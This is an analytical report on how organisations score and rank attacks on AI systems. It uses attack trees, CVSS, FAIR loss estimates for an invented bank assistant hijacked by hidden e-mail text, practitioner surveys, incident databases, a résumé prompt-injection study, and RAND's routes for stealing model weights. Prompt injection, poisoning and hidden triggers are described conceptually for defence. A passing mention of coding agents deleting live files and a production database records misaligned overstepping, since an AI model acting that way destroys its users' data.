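The first step takes the score of its easiest option, 3.89. The second step, delivering the harmful instructions directly or through an outside source, also scores 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. High harm to integrity adds 3.60, bringing the total to 7.5.

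Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the score with different controls in place.

| Controls added | Exploitability of the path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Sessions tied to approved devices | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Stronger protection on all five entry routes | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Checks on the text of prompts only | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protection on all five routes, text checks and human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

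In the second row, the score falls only a little because the attacker can switch to another route. The last row is no better than the third because the hardest step already limits the path. This is the best argument for trees, because a plain list of threats would not show when one control duplicates another or when an attacker can bypass a control.

The tree for the bank's assistant would be simpler. Anyone can send the bank an e-mail, so the attacker has no first step to complete. Stronger logins and approved devices, which greatly lower the hospital's score, would leave the bank's at 7.5. The bank could lower its score only by checking the text of e-mails or by having a clerk approve refunds.

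The numbers are weaker than the diagram because Nagaraja and Bahsi assigned each control's effect instead of measuring it by attacking a system. For each control, they changed an answer in the CVSS formula, for instance from "low" to "high" complexity once a filter is in place. A poor filter and an excellent one would get the same credit. Alerts and logs get none because they don't make a single attack harder, although they can greatly reduce the eventual loss.

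Scoring a whole path by its hardest step also understates the value of several barriers. An attacker with a 50% chance of passing each of five independent steps completes all five about 3% of the time, but under this rule five equally hard steps score the same as one.

Nagaraja and Bahsi knew of the finding by Mansour Bahar and Wazan and expected scores to differ more between whole paths than between single attacks. But before any controls were added, 13 of their 15 paths scored 7.5, the highest score possible, because they had set the same impact level for every goal and most paths reached the maximum for exploitability. They reply that the total matters less than how it changes when a control is added, and that two paths with the same score can need quite different defences. That is fair, but it means the tree is better for choosing where to put a control than for deciding which of 15 threats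 comes first.

### FAIR and the bank's expected loss

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) produces an amount of money. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, describe its two main parts, which are how often a loss happens and how large it is. The first part has two components of its own: how often someone attempts the attack, and how susceptible the organisation is. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

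Expected annual loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × cost of each success

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 200 e-mails a year with hidden instructions, 5% of them work, and each success costs $40,000. All the bank's figures here are invented. The cost is much higher than a single refund because it includes repeated claims before anyone notices, the investigation, and compensation to customers. Ten attacks succeed each year, so the inherent risk is an expected loss of $400,000 a year.

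The bank now considers adding a filter that removes hidden text. The residual risk depends on how many of the ten successful attacks the filter would have stopped.

| Invented example | No filter | Filter stops 50% | Filter stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of each | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $400,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |

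The last two columns describe the same filter. If it costs $250,000 a year, the bank comes out $110,000 ahead when the filter stops 90% of the attacks and $50,000 behind when it stops half. The supplier may promise 90%, and the risk manager may enter that figure in good faith, but the bank can find out which column is right only by testing the filter on its own assistant. Even then, a handful of test e-mails would give only a rough figure.

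An expected loss is also an average, so the loss in any one year can differ from it. If the bank has one successful attack a year on average, and attacks succeed or fail independently, it would have none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. Real attacks are probably not independent, because an attacker who finds wording that gets past the filter will use it again and may share it. The bank could therefore go three years without a loss and then have a dozen in a month.

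FAIR can handle this if the analyst enters ranges and probabilities instead of single figures. It specifies which quantities to multiply, but Peters and Eian note that it has no complete procedure for collecting an organisation's own data or for choosing and checking the probabilities. A FAIR result of $412,350 can rest on guesses as rough as those behind a score of 20 on a grid, even though it looks more reliable.

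### Why the inputs are hard to get

The first difficulty is that there are few records of losses. Measuring how often incidents happen can take a lot of data. Peters and Eian, who work for Mnemonic, a Norwegian company that sells security monitoring, used 12 weeks of records from 110,924 ordinary computers in 23 organisations to predict which machines would have a security incident the following week. Of about 953,000 weekly records, only 0.134%, or fewer than 1,300, involved an incident.

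Given one machine that later had an incident and one that did not, the study's program ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time. Its accuracy was above 99.8%, but that figure means little, because a program that always predicted "no incident" would do about as well. The study covers how often incidents happen, not what they cost. A bank with a single assistant collects only 52 weekly records a year, and it may miss some successful attacks because a false refund that nobody questions looks like an ordinary one.

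Some researchers use public collections of AI incidents to fill the gap. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 incidents into 29 groups and ranks each group's likelihood by its number of incidents. Prompt injection had 42, poisoning of training data 31 and model extraction 12. The bank could not get its 5% from these counts, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many systems were exposed. Extraction may also have a low count because it is hard to notice. The largest group, with 66 incidents, was toxic or misleading output, which often involves no attacker.

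CORTEX starts by assuming an impact of 4 out of 5 for every group, then adjusts it using information from other sources. It converts likelihood (L) and impact (I) into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 − e^(−k × L × I). Organisations that are more averse to risk choose a larger k. The curve flattens as L × I rises, so it gives less emphasis to differences among the most serious risks, although Muhammad and colleagues intend it to emphasise those risks. With L × I rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and k set to 4, doubling the product from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the score by 0.25, while doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 raises it by only 0.16. Without the rescaling, the smallest whole-number product, 1, would score 0.98.

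Further layers adjust the score for the setting, the applicable regulation, technical exposure, public access and the risk that remains after safeguards. A computer then recalculates the score 10,000 times, varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% each in either direction, to show how uncertain it is. That range is also an assumption, and it looks narrow compared with the range for the bank's filter, where the residual loss is five times as high at 50% effectiveness as at 90%.

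Unlike fires and server failures, attackers adapt. In the bank's example, the filter that stops 90% of successful attacks cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5% per attempt. Someone who sends 100 different versions would still have about a 39% chance of at least one success, if each version has the same independent chance of working. If attackers responded to the filter by sending 600 e-mails a year instead of 200, the expected loss would be $120,000, three times the figure in the register. A good test result can also go out of date quickly, because it covers only the tricks the testers knew.

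The system under attack changes as well. A developer can update the bank's rented model, and the new version may resist hidden instructions better or worse than the old one. The bank may also connect the assistant to another database or rewrite its instructions. Muhammad and colleagues criticise existing methods for giving AI systems fixed scores, even though retraining, new data and weakening safeguards can alter the risk. Their repeated calculations show how a score responds to different inputs, but someone still has to measure the new inputs after each change.

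Finally, the impact depends on what the system is allowed to do and where it runs. Moia and colleagues gave user impersonation a CVSS score of 6.4 when the model runs on an outside server and 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device, because the attacker would need to get hold of the device. Permissions can matter even more. If the bank's assistant could only draft replies, the hidden instructions might produce an embarrassing e-mail but no payment.

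The bank can at least partly control how much a successful attack costs. Suppose it limits refunds so that each one costs $4,000 instead of $40,000. The expected loss falls from $400,000 to $40,000 without any filter, the same result as with the filter that stops 90% of attacks. The limit works even when nobody recognises the attack, as long as a customer can't get around it by making several smaller claims.

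## Which attacks organisations rank highest, and which have been recorded

The bank's estimate of its yearly losses started from an invented figure of 200 attempted injections a year. A risk manager who wants better evidence can use surveys of which attacks other organisations fear, or records of actual attacks from a few researchers and public databases. The surveys and records often disagree, partly because of how survey questions are worded and partly because some attacks are never noticed or reported.

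### Poisoning first, in 2020 and 2022

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation. Sometimes one person held both roles. Eighteen organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. None were start-ups, and most were American or European.

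The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and asked, "Which attack would affect your org the most?" Each organisation could pick only one.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model extraction | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from a model | 4 |
| A model with a hidden trigger | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Evasion | 2 |
| Five others, including supply-chain attacks | 0 |

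The votes add up to 29, so either one organisation voted twice or the table has an error. Poisoning's lead depends on how the list divides the attacks. The three attacks that extract information from a model received 13 votes in total, more than poisoning. But a hidden trigger is usually a form of poisoning, and adding its four votes brings poisoning to 14.

Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would do the most damage, so an organisation could vote for poisoning while thinking it very unlikely. They suggest that respondents had Microsoft's chatbot Tay in mind, and a financial technology firm told them it feared a similar attack on its product recommendations. Nobody voted for attacks through the supply chain or software dependencies, but two years later attackers used that route with the false torchtriton package.

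Poisoning ranked first again in a larger survey. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 people, mostly engineers, researchers and data scientists who work with machine learning. The sample included 35 academics with no industry experience. The researchers recruited many participants by direct message in online communities and paid none. Austrian public bodies and a Sardinian foundation partly funded the work.

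The researchers first asked respondents to name the most pressing security challenges in their daily work, before any attack appeared in the questionnaire. They then tagged each theme in the answers. Data came up 52 times, often in replies as vague as "data security", and ordinary computer security came up 35 times. Attacks on machine learning came up 21 times, including seven mentions of poisoning, three of evasion and one of model extraction.

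The questionnaire then described several attacks in two sentences each, without naming them, and asked how relevant each one was. Respondents rated poisoning the most relevant. The researchers had made up one of the attacks, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still called it highly relevant. A respondent may therefore express concern about an attack just because a survey has described it.

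The ratings also depended on the respondent. People who said they knew about attacks on machine learning rated the real attacks as more relevant, although they were no more likely to have experienced one. Staff at IT security companies worried more than others about hidden triggers, evasion and inference about training data. Ten of the organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed were cybersecurity firms, so their interviewees may have been more worried than people in industry as a whole.

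### Why practitioners called an attack relevant or irrelevant

Grosse and colleagues also asked for a short reason for each rating. Between 40 and 69 people replied to each of these questions, and the table shows how often the most common reasons came up.

| Attack | Reasons for calling it relevant | Reasons for calling it irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Matters in our application (10); harms the model's performance (9) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14); doesn't fit our use (9); no credible attacker (8) |
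| Evasion | Harms the model's performance (11); leads to wrong decisions (4) | Outsiders can't reach the inputs (11); doesn't fit our use (10); no credible attacker (7) |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Would be a data breach (21) | Doesn't fit our use (10); data isn't sensitive (9) |
| Model extraction | Loss of intellectual property (8); harm to the business (5); gain for a competitor (5) | Doesn't fit our use (13); outsiders can't query the model (7) |

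People who called an attack relevant mostly described the harm it would do, while those who called it irrelevant mostly described what would stop it. The first group was thinking about impact and the second about likelihood, which a risk grid multiplies together. Two engineers at the same company could therefore agree on every fact about its training data and still give opposite answers. If survey respondents are asked only whether an attack is "relevant" or "concerning", each has to decide whether to consider impact or likelihood.

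Six respondents said that evasion mattered but was not a security problem. One of them attributed it to overfitting, a common fault in which a model learns its training examples too closely. The risk manager at the bank would want to know about this fault too, but it calls for better training data, not a fraud investigation.

The reasons for irrelevance are the more useful half of the table for a company ranking its own risks, because the company can check whether they apply to its own models. The most common reason for calling evasion irrelevant is that outsiders can't reach the model's inputs. That doesn't apply to the bank's assistant, since anyone can email the bank, but it may well apply to a model that values the bank's own office buildings.

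### What outsiders can reach in practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) later examined those obstacles across many systems. The researchers asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see or change in one of their AI projects, then compared the answers with what academic papers assume. Respondents came from every part of the world, though three quarters of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. The survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it gives a better picture of companies that build or adapt models than of deployers like the bank.

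| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Direct access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Evasion, by calculation | The model itself, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, by trial and error | A way to submit inputs and see answers | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | The same | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | The same | 37.3% |

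These figures count opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. They exclude systems whose owners left the relevant questions blank, as up to a quarter of respondents did. Even so, few of these systems are directly exposed to the attack that practitioners ranked first in 2020 and 2022, while about a third are open to attacks that require only querying the model and seeing its answers.

However, an attacker could poison a model indirectly, by tampering with a public source before the company collects data from it. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources, while 47.1% took none. About half of all respondents (48.1%) started from someone else's model and trained it further on their own data. An attacker could plant a hidden trigger in the original model without access to that data.

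The academic papers often assumed that attackers had more access than respondents' systems allowed. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. Respondents typically drew either a large share of their data from public sources or none. The attacks in most extraction papers needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries and another 15.6% allowed fewer than 100.

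That mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows more. About 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries, including 15.6% who set no limit. Grosse and colleagues also make this point and conclude that all six attacks they studied are possible against some real systems. A company should check its own query limit before accepting a published success rate.

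### The 2026 surveys

Attacks on AI systems ranked first among the threats that security leaders said they were least prepared for in PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). Half of the security leaders named them, ahead of cloud-related threats (40%), breaches at third parties (34%) and ransomware (33%). PwC, which sells advice on all of these threats, surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries through its research arm between May and July 2026. Over a third of them worked for companies with revenues of at least $5 billion.

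Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, describes this group as security and technology executives and says they ranked their top five gaps. The 50% therefore covers only some of the 3,934, and PwC's summary doesn't give their number. A preparedness gap also doesn't measure danger. The bank might expect ransomware to cost it far more than hijacked assistants, but still leave ransomware off its list because it has backups and has rehearsed using them.

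In answer to a second question, security and risk leaders named the "AI-enabled attacks" they were least prepared for. Autonomous botnets, networks of hijacked computers directed by AI, came first with 53%, followed by adversarial attacks and data poisoning with 52% each. The adversarial attacks Markovic describes are evasion attacks, so two of the top three "AI-enabled" attacks are attacks on AI systems. An attacker might use AI to write the poisoned records, but poisoning does not require it.

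Because of the chart's title, a manager looking for evidence about AI-enabled attacks would pick up two numbers about something else, and a manager looking for evidence about poisoning might never open the chart. A press report, *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (Muncaster, 2026), has already merged the two questions. It says 52% of respondents consider adversarial AI attacks the biggest preparedness gap, but in PwC's account the 52% comes from the list of AI-enabled attacks, and respondents were choosing their top five gaps, not the single biggest.

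Comparing PwC's results with those of the year before is also risky, because the earlier survey asked respondents for their top three threats and the later one asked for their top five. In the earlier edition, *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, cloud-related threats came first with 33%, followed by attacks on connected products (28%), breaches at third parties (27%) and quantum computing (26%). The figure for cloud threats then rose to 40%. If respondents chose at random from a list of 15 threats, each threat would get 20% under a top three and 33% under a top five, so the percentages would rise even if nobody had become more worried.

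PwC also changed its question about AI. The earlier survey asked which AI attack scenarios most concerned organisations over the next 12 months, and the top answers were AI-powered malware (62%), AI-powered supply chain attacks (56%) and deepfakes (48%), according to PwC's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* (2026). In all three, attackers use AI. Poisoning and evasion ranked highest a year later, which could reflect a real change in what leaders fear, or the change in the question from "most concerned" to "least prepared".

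Security staff gave a different picture in September 2026, when O'Reilly, a company that sells technical books and training, surveyed 209 of them. Markovic (2026), in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*, reports that 49% counted data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns, and the same share worried about colleagues trusting unchecked AI output. Neither of these two leading concerns requires an attacker, and only 11% of respondents named prompt injection.

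The 50% in PwC's survey and the 11% in O'Reilly's could describe the same group of people. PwC asked about readiness for every kind of attack on AI systems, while O'Reilly asked about worry over prompt injection, which is only one kind. A security officer at the bank could tell PwC that the bank is badly prepared for attacks on its assistant, and also tell O'Reilly that staff pasting customer files into chatbots is the bigger concern.

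Some survey answer options cover both attacks and mistakes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* presents a survey by Darktrace, a security vendor, in which 61% of security leaders were most concerned about "the exposure of sensitive data". The accompanying text describes this as a worry about people manipulating AI systems, but a respondent thinking of a leak by staff, like Samsung's, would have chosen the same answer.

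### What the 139 practitioners had experienced

Questions about past events have the same problem. The 2022 survey asked its 139 respondents whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. In a BCG survey of December 2026, a similar share (21%) had seen their AI systems manipulated. But Grosse and colleagues also asked for a short description, and the answers show that "circumvention" covered a wide range of events.

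| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another kind of computer attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people, 3.6% of the sample, described a recognisable attack on machine learning, and two of the three evasion cases may not count because an attack has to be deliberate. In those two, driverless cars misread images and planned dangerous routes, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Without them, three of the five cases remain, or about 2% of the sample.

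One of the three came from recruitment, where job seekers were flooding a system to find out what worked. Another was a brief remark about systems retrained to give false outputs. In the third, a partner company's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The bank would not stop that kind of poisoning by filtering e-mail from outsiders.

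The count also missed at least one evasion attack. In answer to a later question, a respondent described users who tested different comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared the results so that others could get past them. The respondent mentioned this only to make a point about another attack, which suggests that people who deal with such behaviour every day may not think of it as an attack on an AI system.

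Respondents who had experienced a circumvention were not significantly more concerned about any individual attack than those who had not. Those who expected to become a target in the next 12 months were more concerned about poisoning and evasion, but both the expectation and the concern are opinions.

### Collections of incidents

Two years later, the same group assembled a database of 32 security incidents involving AI (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024, *When Your AI Becomes a Target*). They combined published reports with incidents they had collected themselves, because the published reports usually left out details of the company and the application. Those details are needed to work out what the attacker wanted or how to prevent a repeat.

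Many of the 32 incidents happened because someone had not followed established good practice in security or privacy. This fits Smith and Ingram's doubt that real attackers will often bother with mathematical methods. For direct attacks on AI, the researchers thought that restricting access to the system might help, but they found little research on what works. The 32 cases are too few to show how common each cause is, and they include only incidents that somebody noticed and was willing to describe.

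Larger collections exist, but most of their entries are not about attacks on AI systems. *Position* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, later revised) compares nine of these collections as they stood on 25 June 2025. Five of the nine appear below.

| Collection | Entries | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | More than 4,500 | Harm of all kinds involving AI, from media and research |
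| huntr | More than 1,500 | Software flaws that registered users submit |
| AI Incident Database | More than 1,000 | Harm of all kinds, from media and research |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Incidents that practitioners reported anonymously, among others |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Attacks on AI and attacks using AI, from media and research |

Security teams consult the smallest collection in the table most readily because MITRE links its case studies to the ATLAS catalogue of techniques. The catalogue listed about twice as many techniques in September 2025 as the collection had case studies in June. Some of the case studies come from research papers, so an entry may describe a researcher's demonstration rather than a crime. The bank can learn from ATLAS that an attack is possible, and the case studies can show what it looked like, but there are too few of them to estimate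 how often it happens.

The AI Incident Database has grown since then, and its numbering had passed 1,700 by late 2026. Recent entries include a coding agent that reportedly deleted about 48,000 live project files and another that deleted an engineer's production database during a test. Neither case involved an attacker. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by cause and severity, and it warns users that the database depends on submissions. Its growth may therefore reflect more incidents, more AI use or more reporting. In the CORTEX count by Muhammad and colleagues, prompt injection made up less than 4% of incidents.

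Counts of software flaws are even larger. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at TrendAI, which sells security products, counted 2,130 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. A disclosed flaw shows that someone could attack a system, and often that a researcher found the weakness before a criminal did. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is an example.

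### Hidden text in 200,000 résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched for attacks directly instead of relying on reports. They built a detector for text that a person can't see but a model will read, and found such text in about 1% of roughly 200,000 real résumés from hireEZ, a hiring platform that uses language models to screen applicants. They describe the work as the first systematic study of prompt injection in a widely used application.

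The résumés date from July 2019 to December 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article, reports that the practice increased sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to online videos and free templates that teach applicants how to do it. One of the study's authors was hireEZ's chief AI scientist when the company collected the data, and the US National Science Foundation funded part of the research.

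The case closely resembles the bank's e-mail, since in both an outsider hides text in a document that the organisation has invited people to send. But more than 90% of the hidden passages contained no explicit instruction. Many applicants probably only added invisible keywords to look better qualified, which works more like evasion than prompt injection. Fewer than 200 résumés, or fewer than one in 1,000, contained prompt injection as usually defined.

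Some of those applicants may have sent hidden text without knowing it, because a downloaded template can already contain it. In such cases only whoever wrote the template acted deliberately, so it is hard to count the attackers.

For ethical reasons, the study also did not test whether hidden text changed any applicant's chances, and at hireEZ a human makes the final screening decision. The bank could therefore use the result to estimate attempts per year in its loss formula, but not the share that succeed. If the assistant read 20,000 e-mails a year and 1% carried hidden text, the bank would face the 200 attempts it had assumed. But the share of its e-mails with hidden text could be far lower, because a job seeker who adds keywords risks little, while a customer who orders a bank to pay out money is attempting fraud.

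Mike Loukides of O'Reilly used the 1% figure to argue that too few security staff (11%) worry about prompt injection. The study supports the claim that people now routinely attempt this kind of manipulation. It doesn't show that the attempts cause losses, which a security officer would need to know when deciding which threats to prioritise.

### How far the fears match the records

Organisations' fears match their experience most closely for data leaks by staff, which are not attacks. These leaks topped O'Reilly's list, and Coker (2026) reports in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* that 47% of security leaders surveyed by BlackFog had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. BlackFog sells software that stops data from leaving a company, so it has an interest in a high figure. Still, over half of O'Reilly's respondents said that colleagues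 at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved tools.

Poisoning ranked first in 2020 and 2022 and near the top of PwC's second list in 2026, yet only two of the 139 practitioners described a case. Model extraction ranked second in 2020, and none of the 139 described a case. By contrast, few of O'Reilly's respondents put prompt injection among their main concerns, although it outnumbers poisoning and extraction in the CORTEX count and hireEZ alone received about 2,000 résumés with hidden text.

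The records cannot show that organisations fear the wrong attacks, because some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that companies suffer 100 injections and 100 poisonings in a year. They notice half of the injections, because a strange refund or reply reveals the attack, but only 5% of the poisonings, because ordinary tests rarely reveal a hidden trigger. If they report a fifth of what they notice, the public record will contain ten injections and one poisoning, even though the two were equally common.

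Nobody knows what share of attacks organisations detect. The 2023 survey asked its 271 respondents to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and spread evenly on both sides, roughly as one would expect if respondents were guessing, and Grosse and colleagues judged them too uninformative to use. An organisation that reports no attacks may have had none, or may have been unable to detect them.

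Underreporting affects every kind of attack. A bank that admits a customer tricked its assistant gains little, and invites imitators and questions from its regulator. Other errors inflate the counts, because vendors profit from high numbers, newspapers favour strange stories, and loosely worded survey questions cause accidents to be counted as attacks. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), from a company that sells protection for AI systems, found that 15% of respondents had had a security incident involving generative AI in the past year. Biased outputs, which can occur without an attacker, were among the most common kinds.

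Organisations' level of concern is also a poor guide to how often attacks happen when the threat is easy to see. In O'Reilly's survey, 55% of respondents had encountered phishing messages written by AI in the past year, more than any other attack, but only a quarter listed it among their main concerns. Loukides suspects that people are used to phishing and trust their filters and training to handle it. If so, low concern partly reflects confidence in controls, and a survey of concerns measures something closer to residual risk than to inherent risk.

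The evidence indicates that outsiders try to manipulate AI systems that read their documents, and that many of the known attempts use methods that need few resources. The records are not enough to rank the other attacks reliably. For those, the 2023 survey's questions about access are a better starting point for the bank than any ranking, because it can find out, without waiting for an incident, who is able to change its training data or query its models.

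### A common way to report attacks

For records to improve, companies would need to report attacks in a comparable form. Bieringer and colleagues, whose employers include IBM, the German Federal Office for Information Security and the group behind the AI Incident Database, argue that neither existing kind of report is adequate. AI incident reports describe harm and cybersecurity reports describe software flaws, but a report of an attack on an AI system needs parts of both.

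The OECD's common format for AI incidents has 29 fields, including who suffered harm and how, but none for who the attacker was or which weakness they used. Under that format, the bank could report that it lost 900 euros through an AI system, but another bank reading the entry would learn nothing about the hidden text. Bieringer and colleagues find the same gap in the EU's AI Act, which defines the incidents companies must report by the harm and impact they cause, not by whether they originated in an attack.

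Cybersecurity reporting has the opposite shortcoming. Its main list of flaws, CVE, covers publicly available software, so others can inspect the faulty part and confirm the problem. A company usually keeps its model and training data secret, and outsiders may be unable to reproduce the attack without them. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the flaw. Evasion can work on almost any model that accepts inputs, and the bank and its developer could each reasonably say that the other should fix the assistant's weakness.

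Bieringer and colleagues start by borrowing four terms from cybersecurity, which the bank's case can illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | A type of fault that someone could exploit | Language models can't reliably tell instructions from other text |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a particular system | The assistant reads invisible text and can pay refunds |
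| Attack | A threat that someone carries out | The customer sends the e-mail |
| Incident | An event that harms or could harm confidentiality, integrity or availability | The bank pays 900 euros, or the filter stops the e-mail just in time |

The words "could harm" matter most for scoring risks because they make failed attempts, such as a blocked e-mail, worth reporting. Public databases that rely on news stories will almost never contain such attempts, since journalists rarely report events like a refund that a bank did not pay.

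Bieringer and colleagues also propose an independent third party to oversee reporting and guide the organisations involved. Unlike a public database of harms, this body could give the details of a vulnerability to the people who need to fix it before telling everyone else. They admit they have not solved the hardest problems: how to protect trade secrets, how to make someone take responsibility for a vulnerability, and how much detail a report needs before other companies can learn from it. Meanwhile, MITRE has been developing its own scheme for sharing information about AI incidents.

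They go too far in calling the adaptation of existing methods "doomed to fail". They acknowledge that CVE already covers some flaws in AI software, such as one in the TensorFlow library, and the 2,130 flaws that Girnus and colleagues counted were recorded through CVE. The case for a new method is stronger for attacks like the bank's, where the software worked as designed and the model followed the wrong person's instructions.

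## How AI developers rank threats to their own models

The bank can recover from a hijacked assistant by compensating customers, tightening its refund rules and switching the assistant off while engineers work on it. A developer whose weights are stolen has no such remedy, because the thief holds a working copy that the developer can't switch off, update or get back. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reports that this has already happened to one leading model and perhaps to a second, citing leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral.

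The weights are also valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models at the time. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. A thief would also need computers and the model's basic design, but the design is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be inferred from them.

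The bank's loss formula is a poor fit for this risk because nobody knows how many people try to steal weights each year or how many succeed, and much of the harm falls on others. If criminals used a stolen model to help make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on the victims, so a developer that counted only its own losses would spend too little on security. RAND similarly argues that letting each organisation set its own requirements is reasonable when the organisation mostly risks its own money, but not when the public is exposed. Developers' safety policies therefore tend to start from how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands and which attackers the defences have to stop.

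### Attackers and their routes to the weights

The scale that developers and their critics now use comes from RAND's study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways someone could steal a model's weights or imitate the model. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the work.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated |
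| Misusing real logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving one away |
| Breaking the access-control system | 4 | A flaw in the software that checks identities |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Model extraction |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering a data centre |
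| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Only five of the 38 routes RAND lists for stealing model weights are specific to AI. RAND left out AI-specific attacks that are unlikely to help anyone steal weights, including data poisoning, which practitioners ranked first in 2020 and 2022. It included prompt injection only where it makes a computer run an attacker's code. The study does not cover sabotage of a model or keeping it available, so it ranks threats to the weights and not all the threats a developer faces.

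RAND then sorted attackers into five tiers by their resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. For each tier, experts scored each attack route from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic protection. Attackers who try repeatedly have better odds, as they did against the bank's e-mail filter, and they need to succeed only once to steal a model's weights.

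These scores are opinions, like the ranks on a likelihood-by-impact grid. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary computer break-ins, but disagreed much more about physical intrusion, supply chains and spies. On the AI-specific routes, they mainly agreed that the uncertainty was large.

RAND warns that a count of detected attacks will understate the threat from states. Many national-security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also warns that analysts tend to judge an attack by its price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into a web browser, although a state that has already paid for the method can reuse it for much less.

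### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5) corresponds to one tier of attacker. The researchers generally put a defence in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack route it blocks, then adjusted the lists with experts. Each level also includes all the defences in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
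| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that need a second proof of identity; access logs |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Tightly restricted access to weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
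| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national-security agencies. It cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such attacks. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, but it leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. The risk register first becomes a requirement at SL3.

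A developer can't reach a security level by offsetting weakness in one area with strength in another. Excellent software security doesn't protect against a bribed employee, and an attacker who finds one forgotten copy of the weights can bypass every other measure. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. A developer that allowed this would fail SL2, however much it had spent on its data centres.

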